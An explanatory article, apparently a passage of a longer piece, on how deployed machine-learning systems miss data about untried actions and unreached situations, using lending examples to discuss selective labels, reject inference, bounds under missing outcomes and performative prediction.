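# Exploring what a deployed machine-learning system has never observed, through continual data collection and simulation

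## What a deployed model records and what it never sees

A deployed machine-learning system is a model that an organisation uses on real cases, such as scoring loan applications, recommending products or steering vehicles. Machine learning fits a program to examples instead of having people write its rules, so what a system does well depends on the examples its developers had. Once the system is running, most new examples come from its own operation. The organisation records what the system did and what followed, and engineers later retrain the model on these records. The records cover only the actions that the system took in the situations that it met. Continual data collection fills some of the gaps by deliberately gathering new records from the world for as long as the system runs. Simulation fills some by using a program to predict what would have happened.

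### The loop of a deployed system

*Lecture 6* of an online course on building machine-learning products (Tobin, Le and Rachakonda, 2022) divides the cycle into stages. The team decides which data to store (logging) and selects the records worth labelling with a correct answer (curation). A trigger then starts a retraining run, for which engineers choose the data, test the new model offline, and release it while monitoring how it performs with users. As a first strategy, the lecture suggests logging everything, labelling a uniform random sample, and retraining once a week on, say, the last month's data. It warns that a uniform sample may miss rare cases on which the model needs to perform well. A team can fix this by sampling its log differently, but only if the log contains those cases.

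For most purposes, a deployed system can be described in four steps. The system observes a situation *x* (an application form, a camera image) and chooses an action *a* (approve, brake). The organisation records the outcome *y*, and engineers retrain the model on the growing set of records. The system's *policy*, π(*a* | *x*), gives the probability that it takes action *a* in situation *x*. Many policies involve no chance. For example, if a lender approves every applicant whose score clears a threshold and rejects the rest, each probability is zero or one. The *propensity* of a chosen action is the probability the policy gave it. The *logged data* are the accumulated records of situations, actions and outcomes. The *unobserved region* contains every combination of situation and action for which the logged data hold few or no records.

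Whether a gap matters depends on what somebody wants to do next. A lender that intends to go on refusing the same people can live without knowing how they would have repaid. The trouble starts when it considers a new policy. *Coverage*, which statisticians also call overlap or support, is the extent to which the logged data include the situations and actions that the new policy would produce. As a minimum it requires, in every situation the new policy would meet,

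π_new(*a* | *x*) > 0 implies π_old(*a* | *x*) > 0,

so that the old policy had at least some chance of taking any action the new one might take. The condition is weaker than it looks, since an action with a probability of one in ten thousand satisfies it and may still be absent from a year of records. And organisations that screen people often fail to meet even this. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) calls the assumption rarely reasonable in such settings, because the people whom human decision-makers find easy to turn down never enter the labelled data.

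### Outcomes that exist only for accepted cases

Screening decisions produce *selective labels*, meaning that the organisation records an outcome only for the cases it accepted. The term comes from research on bail, where a judge must release a defendant for the court to learn whether they would return for trial. Employers face the same pattern. *Hiring as Exploration* (2024) used data from a firm that had demographic details for every applicant but a measure of quality only for those it had interviewed.

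D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes encountering selective labels as a graduate student, while consulting for a company that made very small loans. Human loan officers had decided the applications, and the company wanted to know whether a model would make better decisions. The company could check whether borrowers had repaid loans that the officers approved and the model would have refused, but it had no repayment records for applicants whom the officers had refused and the model would have approved. An organisation can therefore use its own records to check a stricter policy, but can only partly check a more lenient one. A lender wondering whether it could safely extend credit to more people would lack repayment data for those additional borrowers.

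The unobserved region can be very large. In *Hidden Tails*, Mansouri (2026) assembled 390,644 applications made in 2012 to LendingClub, an American loan company. Of these, 53,367 became loans with a known outcome. Another 180,903, about 46%, had a recorded credit score below 660, the company's minimum, and none led to a loan. Mansouri could make estimates for that group only by extending a statistical model of the loans LendingClub issued, and he labels them as extrapolation.

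Testing a model on accepted cases hides the problem, because the test set is missing the same cases as the training set. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect by simulating a lender that repeatedly retrained on the applicants it had accepted. A test on accepted applicants estimated the share of bad loans at about 1.4%. Among applicants from the whole population, about 21% of the loans the same model would have approved were bad.

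### Untried actions and unreached situations

How often a combination of situation and action turns up in the log is a product of two factors:

P_log(*x*, *a*) = P_log(*x*) · π_old(*a* | *x*),

the frequency of the situation times the probability that the old policy takes the action there. Either factor can be zero, and the remedy depends on which.

An *untried action* is a response that the policy never makes to a situation that comes up all the time. The standard example is refusing a loan. The lender has the applicants' incomes and credit histories on file, and it could start to record whether those it refuses would repay by approving one of them, but it might lose money. Kozodoi and colleagues report an experiment of this kind by Monedo, a lender that issued micro-loans in Spain. Besides the 39,579 applications that it accepted and the 18,047 that it rejected in the usual way, Monedo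 approved 1,967 at random. Customers fell behind for at least three consecutive months on 39% of the loans it had chosen to make and 66% of the random ones. Monedo's usual refusals were therefore well founded on the whole, but it needed the random loans to find out how well.

Trying different actions in familiar situations will not produce data about an *unreached situation*. Suppose a city opens a junction whose layout no car in a company's fleet has met. Varying how the cars brake or change lanes on the roads they already use produces no record of that junction. Someone has to send a car there, copy the layout on a test track or build it in a *simulator*, a program that predicts what would follow an action. But someone must first suspect that such layouts exist, which is perhaps the harder part, because no case comes in, as an applicant does, to remind anyone that data is missing.

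*General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration* (Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette, 2022) similarly distinguishes exploration within one environment, which aims to find the best behaviour there, from exploration across environments, which brings in new challenges. *Exploration* means choosing an action or collecting data for what it will teach, even when another choice looks better now. The paper's running example is a virtual assistant that shops and searches the web for its user. An assistant trained in a fixed simulation of the web may try every button on every simulated page and still have no experience of page designs that the simulation lacks.

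The two gaps can be linked when actions have lasting consequences, because leaving an action untried can also leave situations unreached. A delivery robot that always turns right at a fork has never tried turning left, and it won't encounter the situations in the left-hand corridor until it does. The effect is milder in lending, though a lender that never makes someone a first loan will also never have to decide on a second.

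### A lender with five records

One small example, with invented figures, makes it possible to put a price on these gaps. A lender receives 1,000 applications a month, 700 from people in group A and 300 from people in group B. It can tell the groups apart and knows nothing else of use about the applicants. Group A repays 90% of the time. Group B would repay 85% of the time if it got loans. A repaid loan earns the lender 100 and a default loses it 400, so at a repayment rate *p* the expected profit on a loan is

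100*p* − 400(1 − *p*) = 500*p* − 400,

which is zero at *p* = 0.8. Lending to either group would pay.

The lender does not know the 85%. It once made five loans to group B, and three of the five borrowers repaid. It now believes group B repays 60% of the time and expects to lose 100 on each loan, so it refuses all 300 applicants each month.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants per month | 700 | 300 |
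| True repayment rate | 90% | 85% |
| Rate the lender believes | 90% | 60% |
| True expected profit per loan | 50 | 25 |
| Profit per loan the lender expects | 50 | −100 |
| Decision | approve all | refuse all |

Loans to group A bring in 35,000 a month on average. Loans to group B would add 7,500, but the lender's accounts don't show that this sum is missing. Ordinary bad luck could have led the lender to miss it. If 85% of a group repay, five loans will yield three or fewer repayments about one time in six.

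The lender is practising *exploitation*, which means choosing the action that looks best on its present estimates. Approving a few applicants from group B to learn more about them would be *exploration*. The lender estimates that each of these loans would lose 100, but they would actually earn 25 on average. The lender can't know this in advance, and the Monedo figures show that a refused group can also turn out to be a bad risk.

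*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) analyses almost exactly this lender. In its model, a success earns 1 − *c*, a failure costs *c*, and a refusal earns nothing, so lending breaks even at a success rate of *c*. Wei computes the case *c* = 0.8, which matches the stakes in the example when they are measured in units of 500. He summarises the lender's knowledge as the number of outcomes observed and the number of successes, here (5, 3). One more loan changes the pair to (6, 4) if it succeeds or (6, 3) if it fails. A refusal leaves the pair at (5, 3), so the belief that led to the refusal does not change.

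### Where the ideas come from

Statisticians have long studied this dilemma as the *bandit problem*, named after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A gambler faces a row of machines with unknown payouts, learns only about the machine he plays, and must divide his coins between the one that has paid best so far and those he has hardly tried. Wei notes that selective labels are a special case with two machines, lending and refusing, where refusing pays nothing and gives no information.

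In credit scoring, analysts treat the subject as a problem of missing data and ask why an outcome is missing. If the lender decided purely on attributes in its files, the outcome is "missing at random", which means that among applicants with identical files, whether the outcome is missing is unrelated to whether the applicant would repay. This no longer holds if a loan officer overrode the score because of something the files omit. The industry usually responds with *reject inference*, estimating how refused applicants would have behaved and adding the estimates to the training or test data. The results have been mixed. Kozodoi and colleagues compared nine ways of correcting the training data on the Monedo loans, judging each by the randomly approved sample. Five ranked below ignoring the refused applicants, and labelling every refused applicant as a bad risk came last. Their own method came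 first, but they still describe reject inference as having modest potential to improve a scoring model.

Exploration has always been a central concern in *reinforcement learning*, where a program learns by acting and receiving rewards, because the program's own behaviour generates its training data. Developers in that field accept worse performance for a while in order to find something better. Developers in *supervised learning*, which fits a model to examples with known answers, mostly treated the dataset as given. Jiang and colleagues argued in 2022 that this division no longer made sense. A model trained once on a fixed dataset has blind spots wherever the dataset does, and reinforcement learning in a fixed simulator has the same weakness because the program can explore only what the simulator's builders put in. They also distinguish *active collection*, which seeks new data where the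 model stands to learn most, from methods that only change the order or frequency in which a model trains on existing data. Reweighting the lender's five records on group B, for example, would not give it any more records.

The lender can get beyond its own records in three ways. It can collect targeted data, for example by buying repayment histories from a competitor that serves group B, just as a carmaker might send survey vehicles to unusual junctions. It can try uncertain actions in the live system by approving some applicants its policy would refuse. Or it can use a simulator, a program built from known rules, data or both. Researchers call a simulator that is itself a trained neural network a *world model*. Simulation avoids the losses from real defaults and the injuries from real crashes, but its predictions can differ from what happens in the real environment, a difference called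 the *sim-to-real gap*. For example, a simulator of group B built from the lender's own five records would predict that 60% of the group repay.

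## Why past data cannot settle what untried actions would do

The lender in the example refuses all 300 of its monthly applicants from group B. If it lent to them, they might repay 60% of the time, which would lose the lender 30,000 a month, or 85% of the time, which would earn it 7,500 a month. The lender's current records would look the same in either case. About 90% of the 700 borrowers from group A repay each month, and the outcome column for the 300 applicants from group B is blank.

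A learning algorithm turns a log into an estimate or a policy, so it returns the same answer in any two worlds that produce the same log. If the correct answers differ, the algorithm is wrong in at least one of those worlds. For example, if the true value is 60% in the first world and 85% in the second, an estimate of 60% is 25 percentage points too low in the second, and an estimate of 72.5% is off by 12.5 points in both. A larger neural network does no better, because it learns from the same log.

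The five old loans to group B are weak evidence about its repayment rate. Three of the five were repaid, which is 2.5 times as likely if the true rate is 60% as if it is 85%, so a statistician who began with even odds between the two worlds would now favour the 60% world by 2.5 to 1. After ten more years of refusals, the odds would still be 2.5 to 1. Statisticians call a quantity *identifiable* if it has the same value in any two worlds that would generate the same data. Group B's repayment rate is not identifiable from records of refusals, so accumulating more of them does not reduce the uncertainty about it the way more data reduces ordinary sampling error.

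### Bounds in place of an estimate

The log still rules some things out. Suppose the lender wants to know what share of loans would be repaid if it lent to everyone, and sets its five old loans aside. Writing *p* for group B's unknown repayment rate, the answer is

0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × *p* = 0.63 + 0.3*p*.

Since *p* lies somewhere between 0 and 1, the overall rate lies between 0.63 and 0.93. The interval is 0.3 wide, which is exactly the share of applicants whose outcomes the lender never sees. The same holds for any yes-or-no outcome. Let *Y* = 1 mean that an applicant would repay a loan, and *Z* = 1 that the lender made one. Then

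P(*Y* = 1, *Z* = 1) ≤ P(*Y* = 1) ≤ P(*Y* = 1, *Z* = 1) + P(*Z* = 0).

The lower bound is reached if every refused applicant would have defaulted, and the upper bound if every one would have repaid. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (Liu, Molinari and Velez, 2026) makes the general point that, without assumptions about how the decision-maker selected cases, the observed data are compatible with any repayment probabilities for the refused applicants. The paper follows the econometrician Charles Manski, who studied selectively observed data in the 1980s.

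Under these bounds, the lender's monthly result from lending to everyone could be anywhere from a loss of 85,000 to a profit of 65,000. Real lenders can face wider intervals. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications for consumer credit, and 169 of those loans defaulted. The table shows the intervals that the formula above gives for that bank and for the LendingClub applications from *Hidden Tails*, where 8,644 loans defaulted.

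| | Applications | Share refused | Repayment rate from lending to all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lender in the example | 1,000 a month | 30% | 63% to 93% |
| German bank | 9,780 | 59% | 39% to 98% |
| LendingClub, 2012 | 390,644 | 86% | 11% to 98% |

LendingClub's interval is wider than the German bank's, even though it had forty times as many applications, because it refused a larger share of them.

### When the prediction is a fixed function of the features

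A lender can also lack coverage among the people it accepts. Suppose it uses predicted risk to set the interest rate, and a higher rate makes default more likely. Before changing its model, the lender would want to know how the same borrower would fare under a different prediction. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when historical data can answer this. (*Performativity* is the power of a prediction to change the outcome it predicts.) They assume that the prediction affects the outcome but not who applies, and define the quantity of interest as

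M(*x*, *ŷ*) = E[*Y* | *X* = *x*, do(*Ŷ* = *ŷ*)],

the average outcome for people with features *x* if somebody were to set their prediction to *ŷ*. The "do" marks an intervention, as opposed to a prediction that an observer merely finds in the records.

Most deployed models are deterministic, so the prediction is a fixed function of the features and each *x* appears in the log with only one *ŷ*. Mendler-Dünner and her co-authors prove that M is then not identifiable without further assumptions. In an invented example, *x* is a single measure of risk, the deployed model predicts *ŷ* = *x*, and the true default rate is 0.5*x* + 0.5*ŷ*. Because *ŷ* always equals *x* in the log, three formulas for the default rate fit it perfectly: *x*, *ŷ*, and 0.5*x* + 0.5*ŷ*. The lender then switches to a model that predicts half as much risk, *ŷ* = *x*/2. For a borrower with *x* = 0.2, the three formulas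 forecast default rates of 20%, 10% and 15%. Only the last is right, but the lender cannot tell this from the old records.

They reproduced this failure with census data on incomes, to which they added a simulated effect of predictions. From 200,000 records gathered under a deterministic linear model, they trained a second model to forecast outcomes from both the features and the logged predictions. It attributed the whole outcome to the prediction, and its forecasts for a new deployed model were worse than those of a model that had never seen the predictions. Leaving the predictions out has its own cost. If each unit of prediction shifts the outcome by α, then ignoring this adds

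α² × E[(*f*_new(*x*) − *f*_old(*x*))²]

to the mean squared error when the new model replaces the old. The forecasts therefore get worse the further the new model departs from the one that generated the data.

An analyst can identify the effect of a prediction if the old model made its predictions partly at random. People with the same features then appear in the log with different predictions, and the analyst can compare their outcomes. The coverage condition applies here too, so any prediction the new model would make for a person must have had some chance under the old one. In the census experiment, even a small amount of noise was enough. But in lending, adding noise would mean setting interest rates partly at random, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulatory requirements are an obstacle.

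They also found two ways to manage without randomness. The first works when the deployed model is more complicated than the direct effect of the features. Suppose an analyst knows that the features' direct effect on default is linear, while the old model's predictions also depended on *x*². Any curvature in the default rates must then come from the predictions, and its size shows how strong their effect is. The second works when predictions come in discrete grades such as "high risk" and "low risk". Applicants just above and just below the cut-off are nearly identical but receive different grades, so a jump in outcomes at that point measures the grade's effect. To apply the result to applicants far from the cut-off, the analyst must assume that the grade adds the same amount to everyone's outcome.

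Both routes replace missing data with an assumption about how the world works. The paper acknowledges this and advises using such estimates for small changes to a deployed model, because the conclusions become less reliable the further the new predictions are from the old ones. All of these methods also need a record of what the model predicted at the time, which benchmark datasets rarely include.

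### When the decision-maker knew more than the log

Even a log that contains every action in every situation can mislead if whoever chose the actions knew something the log doesn't record. *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models* (Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a stock trader who can tell whether a stock is about to rise or fall, buys or sells accordingly, and always makes a profit. A model is trained on the trader's actions and results, but not on the trader's information. Every purchase and every sale in its training data led to a profit, so the model correctly learns that when the trader buys, a profit follows.

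Then somebody uses the model as a trader, by having it take whichever action it predicts the expert would take. It can't tell rising stocks from falling ones, so it buys and sells at random and loses half the time. Yet it still predicts a profit after each of its own trades. In symbols,

P(profit | buy) = 1, but P(profit | do(buy)) = 1/2.

The expert's purchase was evidence that the stock would rise, but the model's purchase is not, because the model lacks the expert's information. Statisticians call this hidden information a *confounder* because it influences both the action and the outcome. Douglas and his co-authors suggest that language models can make the same mistake. A model that is unsure who wrote a research paper may guess "Maxwell", then treat the name as though someone who knew the answer had written it, and base further claims on it.

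Loan records can have a similar problem. Suppose that, among applicants with identical files, half have a steady job that they mention only in conversation. These applicants repay 95% of the time and the others 65%. If the loan officer approves only those with the steady job, the log shows a 95% repayment rate for that file, but a model that approved everyone with the same file would get 80%. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) examines this problem in models that use electrocardiograms to predict acute coronary syndrome, a sudden loss of blood flow to the heart. Doctors decide whom to test partly on clinical information outside the electrocardiogram, so the patients with confirmed diagnoses differ from the untested ones in ways the model's input does not capture.

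Retraining the model on its own actions and their real results removes the trader's error. When the model buys, it buys rising and falling stocks equally often, because it observes nothing that distinguishes them. The new records therefore include both profitable and losing purchases, and a model trained on them correctly learns to predict a profit half the time. The results must come from the market, because adding the model's trades to the data with the profits it had predicted would reinforce the mistake.

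Douglas and colleagues tested this on a simulated padlock with 15 switches. The correct setting of ten switches never changed, while the other five took a new random setting in each game. Experts in the training data always knew the full code. A small model that had trained on their games learned the ten fixed settings, and it also learned to expect success after a single attempt at the other five, which made sense for the experts but not for itself. The researchers measured the gap between its predicted and its true chance of success, using a statistic that is zero when the two match. Retraining on the model's own games, with failed attempts marked as failures, cut the gap from 1.3863 to 0.1773. The model's success rate barely moved, from 16.3% to 17.1%. It had learned how often it fails, but it still had no way to see the code. (A model that learned from random play, with no expert games,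 succeeded about 0.05% of the time.)

The log may also omit who was acting. In a card game from the same paper, a player makes three choices between diamonds and hearts. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever follows, and anything else loses. A model trains on games by players who choose at random. Most players who open with a diamond later choose a heart and lose, so only a third of the winners opened with a diamond. If the model copies the winners, its choice of opening reflects how the random players continued. It therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, even though it would then always play the remaining two diamonds and win.

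Repeatedly retraining the model on its own winning games also fixes this. The odds of opening with a diamond start at 1 to 2 and double each round, to 1 to 1, then 2 to 1, then 4 to 1. The paper proves that such retraining converges on the best policy in any game with finitely many states and actions, provided the starting policy gives every action some chance. A player who never opens with a diamond will have no winning games of that kind to learn from, however many rounds of retraining follow.

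### Whether a good model can extrapolate

Models can sometimes predict cases outside their data. A carmaker that has measured braking distances at 50 and 80 kilometres an hour can estimate the distance at 100 fairly well, because the same physics applies at each speed. Similarly, a lender might find that repayment in group A depends almost entirely on income, and use group B's incomes to predict how its members would repay.

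The two-worlds argument still allows the lender to predict repayment in group B from group A's records by assuming that income and repayment are related in the same way in both groups. That assumption rules out one of the worlds, which the log alone could not do, because group A's records would look the same if the relation were different in group B. A carmaker can rely on the laws of motion because physicists have tested them in so many other places. A lender usually has much less reason to trust that a pattern among the people it accepted also holds for those it refused.

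The choice of algorithm can implicitly introduce such an assumption. Kozodoi and colleagues point out that logistic regression fits a smooth trend and continues it beyond the range of its training data, while methods based on decision trees cannot extrapolate past that range. Two models may thus agree closely on accepted applicants but disagree about refused ones, for whom there are no recorded outcomes to show which model is right.

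An analyst who distrusts a full extrapolation can assume less and accept a range. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (2023) splits the value of a new policy into a part the old log covers and a part it does not. Standard methods estimate the covered part, and for the rest the paper derives the tightest bounds that a stated assumption allows, such as that similar cases have similar outcomes. Suppose borrowers at a lender's minimum credit score of 660 repay 85% of the time, and the repayment rate changes by at most half a percentage point for each point of score. Applicants at 640 would then repay between 75% and 95% of the time, but the range for applicants at 560 would be 35% to 100%, which is hardly informative. The analyst has to supply the half-point limit, and records from above 660 can show that it is too small for those scores but cannot show that it holds below 660.

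An analyst can sometimes rank two policies without knowing the missing outcomes. Suppose loan officers approved 80 of 100 applicants of one kind, and 25 of those 80 repaid while 55 defaulted. A new algorithm would approve everyone of this kind. Even if all 20 refused applicants would have repaid, which is the best case for the algorithm, approving everyone would make 55 mistakes and refusing everyone would make 45, so the missing outcomes cannot change the ranking. Liu and colleagues use this reasoning to test whether some alternative to an existing algorithm would be more accurate for two groups of people, and no less fair, whatever the missing outcomes are. Their theorem requires the log to contain both good and bad outcomes for every kind of applicant, so it does not cover a group that a lender always refuses.

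### Outcomes observed elsewhere

Other organisations may have records of the applicants a lender refused. In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) studied how well credit scores predict default among all Americans who apply for a mortgage, including those whom lenders turned down. They had credit reports for 50 million people, and more than 90% of mortgage applicants had some other kind of credit, such as a credit card or a car loan. As a proxy for default by rejected applicants, they used whether the person fell at least 90 days behind on one of these other debts within 24 months.

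Measured this way, the credit score ranked applicants by risk about 7% less accurately for members of ethnic and racial minorities than for others, and about 9% less accurately for people with low incomes than for people with higher incomes. To see whether a better model would close the gap, the researchers trained separate models for each group, gave the smaller groups more weight, and tried machine-learning methods with 219 variables from the credit reports. None of this helped much. Differences in what the reports contained, such as short histories or few past loans, explained roughly half of the gap. For these applicants, at least, the shortage of data seems to have mattered more than the choice of model.

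Default on another kind of debt is still only a proxy for default on a mortgage. Blattner and Nelson show that the two are closely correlated, but they can check this only for people who got a mortgage. A mortgage might also have changed how a rejected applicant coped with other debts. Their second method comes closer to measuring whether rejected applicants would have defaulted. American banks lend more freely just before regulators examine their record of serving local communities, so some people get mortgages they would not have got a few months later. Those borrowers' defaults show how applicants near the borderline for approval behave. Blattner and Nelson still need a statistical model to draw any conclusions about applicants far below it.

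Rejected options are unusually easy to follow in financial markets. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) describes a program that trades on decentralised exchanges, which are automated markets for digital assets. The program can keep tracking the price after it declines a trade. According to the paper, this avoids the selective-labels problem in its own setting but does not solve it in general. The observed price still comes from a market in which the program did not trade, and a purchase large enough to move the market would have had a somewhat different result.

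### Guessing the labels of refused applicants

When no outside record exists, lenders often use reject inference. Kozodoi and colleagues could test it fairly with Monedo's data on 59,593 applications, because they could check each method against the loans that Monedo had made at random.

The method that ranked first among the nine corrections adds only some of the refused applicants to the training data. It first discards those least like the accepted borrowers, because a model's guesses about them are unreliable, and those most like the borrowers, because they would add little. A simple model then scores random batches of the rest. The method keeps only the applicants with the most extreme scores, labels them as good or bad risks, and deliberately adds more bad than good. A more powerful model trains on the enlarged data, and the process stops once that model's estimated performance no longer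 improves. Most of the benefit came from the initial filtering. The team found that labelling every refused applicant, which in theory removes more of the bias, produced less accurate models because so many of the guessed labels were wrong.

Correction made the model more accurate, but by a fairly small amount. The study measures accuracy by the AUC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen defaulter as riskier than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On the randomly approved loans, a model trained only on accepted applicants scored 0.798, and the best correction raised this to 0.817. At approval rates between 20% and 40%, that correction would lower the average share of bad loans from 23.9% to 22.1%.

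Inferred labels helped more in testing models than in training them. To estimate how a model would perform on all applicants, Kozodoi and his co-authors gave each refused applicant a probability of default, usually from the lender's existing scores. They drew good and bad labels at random from these probabilities, computed the model's accuracy, and averaged over many draws. They compared the result with the model's accuracy on the randomly approved loans. The new method's estimate was off from the true AUC by 0.01, while testing on accepted applicants alone was typically off by 0.12. Reweighting the accepted applicants to resemble the whole population did no better than testing on them alone.

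The study's headline figure, a profit gain of about eight percent, comes from this improvement in testing. The researchers calculated it rather than observing it in Monedo's accounts. They assumed an average loan of $375, interest of about 17%, and a loss of half the money owed on default. They then used each testing method to choose what share of applicants to approve, and compared the expected profits. Better testing added $29.27 a loan, while better training added $2.97. The eight percent seems to be $29.27 divided by the $375 lent, which would make it a gain relative to the size of the loan. It is also hard to reconcile with another result in the paper, a maximum gain in return of 5.67 cents for each dollar lent.

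These results support reject inference where the existing scores are already informative about refused applicants, as they apparently were at Monedo, which made its decisions automatically. The lender with five records is in a worse position. If it drew labels for group B from its own estimate, 60% of them would be repayments, and in both worlds the test would confirm that refusing the group was right.

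Choosing a correction is similarly difficult. In simulations by Kozodoi and colleagues, their method did better than an older one, the Heckman model, as long as the lender mostly followed its scores. The Heckman model, which estimates acceptance and repayment together, did better when staff overrode more than about a fifth of decisions for reasons missing from the files. Kozodoi and colleagues observe that lenders cannot usually tell from their data which situation they are in. *The price of a weak shadow variable* reproduces a 2013 analysis, co-written by its author, that corrected for the German bank's refusals. It concludes that the data do not identify the bias that the correction was meant to remove.

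### Learning to avoid the gap

*Offline learning* means choosing a policy from a fixed log, with no chance to try anything new. A program that does this naively will tend to pick actions whose value it has overestimated. It selects whatever looks best, and among many actions that the log covers poorly, a few will look excellent by luck. In live operation, disappointing results would expose the error, but a fixed log gains no new results.

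*Pessimistic* offline learning guards against this by marking down each action according to how little the log reveals about it. In situation *x* it chooses the action with the largest value of

estimated value of *a* in *x* − penalty for uncertainty about *a* in *x*.

The penalty grows as records become scarcer, so the program stays close to what the log covers. The improved algorithm that Liu and colleagues construct uses related worst-case reasoning, maximising the accuracy gain that is certain whatever the missing outcomes are. This caution is sensible for a hospital or a robot maker that must avoid serious mistakes. It limits the harm from not knowing what untried actions would do, but it does not provide that knowledge.

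Suppose the lender judges each group by the lower end of a standard 95% confidence interval for its repayment rate, and lends only if that figure is above 80%, the rate at which lending breaks even. Group A has thousands of records, so its lower end is close to 90%. Group B has three repayments out of five loans, so its lower end is about 15%, and the lender refuses. If all five borrowers had repaid, the lower end would have been 48%, and the lender would still refuse. Even with every loan repaid, group B would need seventeen loans to lift the lower end above 80%, and a lender that follows this rule will never make them.

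## How retraining on a model's own data keeps its errors in place

Suppose the lender with five records retrains its model every month. It refuses everyone in group B, so each month it gains 700 new outcomes from group A and none from group B. The retrained model again estimates group B's repayment rate at 60%. After a year, the lender has 8,400 new outcomes from group A and knows that group's repayment rate to within about a percentage point, but its estimate for group B is still based on the same five loans.

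### Errors that lead to action and errors that lead to refusal

The opposite mistake, overestimating repayment, does not last. Suppose group B's true repayment rate is 60%, but all five early borrowers happened to repay. The lender now expects everyone in group B to repay, so it approves all 300 applicants, and only about 180 of them repay. Retraining lowers the estimate to about 61%, and the lender stops approving applicants from group B.

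| | Good group refused | Bad group accepted |
|---|---|---|
| True repayment rate | 85% | 60% |
| Early record | 3 of 5 repaid | 5 of 5 repaid |
| Chance of a record at least this misleading | 16% | 8% |
| New outcomes in the next month | 0 | 300 |
| Estimate a month later | 60% | about 61% |
| Expected cost | 7,500 every month | 30,000 once |

An error that makes a system act produces the outcomes that correct it, but an error that makes it abstain can persist because it produces no evidence either way. Over time, most of the errors that remain in such a system will be unjustified refusals. A hiring algorithm that learns only from the applicants it chose to interview has the same weakness. A short-lived error can still be more expensive than a lasting one. If the lender had to wait a year to find out who repaid, it would lose 360,000 on the bad group in the meantime, as much as it would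 forgo in four years of refusing the good one.

At a true rate of 85%, the chance that all five early borrowers repay is 44% and the chance that exactly four repay is 39%, which leaves the 16% in the table. That is the risk at the first decision, but a lender that keeps updating can also go wrong later. If it then reconsiders after every loan to group B and stops for good once the running average falls below the break-even rate of 80%, the chance that it eventually stops is about 61%, even though lending to the group is profitable. This is because an early run of defaults ends the lending permanently, while early repayments only allow it to continue. A lender that makes a full month of 300 loans before reconsidering runs much less risk, with a chance under 1% that its average is below 80% at the end of the month.

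### When people react to the model

In the lender's case, the applicants behave the same way whatever the model predicts. Often, though, a prediction changes people's behavior, as when it leads to a higher interest rate that makes default more likely. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction: Past and Future*, trace this problem to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy and so invalidate itself. In 1954, Emile Grunberg, Franco Modigliani and Herbert Simon answered that a forecast can still come true. If the outcome varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast equals the outcome it causes.

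*Performative prediction* is the setting in which deploying a model changes the data on which its owner will later train and judge it. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, write θ for the model's parameters and D(θ) for the distribution of features and outcomes that follows when somebody deploys that model. The function ℓ(*Z*; θ) is the loss, a penalty for predicting badly on a case *Z*. They formalise retraining as *repeated risk minimisation*, in which each new model is the best one for the data that the previous model produced:

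θ_next = the θ that minimises E[ℓ(*Z*; θ)], with *Z* drawn from D(θ_current).

A *stable point* is a model that this procedure leaves unchanged. Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a single stable point if

εβ/γ < 1.

Here ε measures how far the data shift for each unit of change in the parameters, β measures how much a shift in the data can change the slope of the loss, and γ measures how sharply the loss curves upwards around its minimum. The sharper the curve, the less the best model moves when the data shift. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so if that ratio is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

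The proof assumes that the loss is smooth and strongly curved, and that the data respond gradually to changes in the model. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, repeat that retraining is not guaranteed to converge if any of these assumptions fails. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is at least one half and 1 if it is lower. Retraining then makes the prediction alternate between 0 and 1 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also shows that an abrupt response can leave no stable point. This matters for lenders because a cut-off score is an abrupt rule.

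A stable model is not necessarily the best one. Another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, retold here as lending with invented numbers, shows this. Half of a bank's borrowers are risky and would default 70% of the time, and the safe half would default 30% of the time. The model predicts a default rate of 0.5 + θ for the risky half and 0.5 − θ for the safe half. The bank sets interest rates by these predictions, which raises the risky half's true default rate by 0.2θ and lowers the safe half's by the same amount. If θ starts at 0, retraining moves it to 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, approaching 0.25. At 0.25, the model correctly predicts that 75% of the risky borrowers will default.

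In this theory, the *optimal* model is the one with the lowest average loss on the data it brings about. With squared error as the loss, the optimal model is θ = 1/3. It predicts that 83% of the risky borrowers will default, when only 77% do. Its average squared error is still lower than the stable model's, at 0.183 compared with 0.188, because it makes both groups' outcomes more certain and therefore easier to predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this *steering*, as opposed to learning. The bank would achieve the lower error by causing more risky borrowers to default, so a model can be optimal in this sense and still be bad for the people it scores.

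Perdomo and colleagues prove that the stable and optimal models lie close together when the loss responds only mildly to changes in the data. Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) reply in *Outside the Echo Chamber* that in many settings the response is too large for this result to be informative, and that the stable model can even be the worst one available. In one version of their example, θ is a single number, β and γ are both 1, and ε is 0.75. Retraining then multiplies θ by 0.75 each round, so θ converges to zero, consistent with the theorem. But the average loss of a deployed model is −0.25θ², which is highest at zero, so each round of retraining makes the deployed model worse. Starting from θ = 1, the loss rises from −0.25 to −0.14 to −0.08 over the first two rounds.

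The bank's engineers would see no sign of this in their data. At a stable point, the current model is the best possible fit to the data it produces, and the engineers can't tell from those data how a different model would do once deployed. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers for this reason.

### When refused cases drop out of the training data

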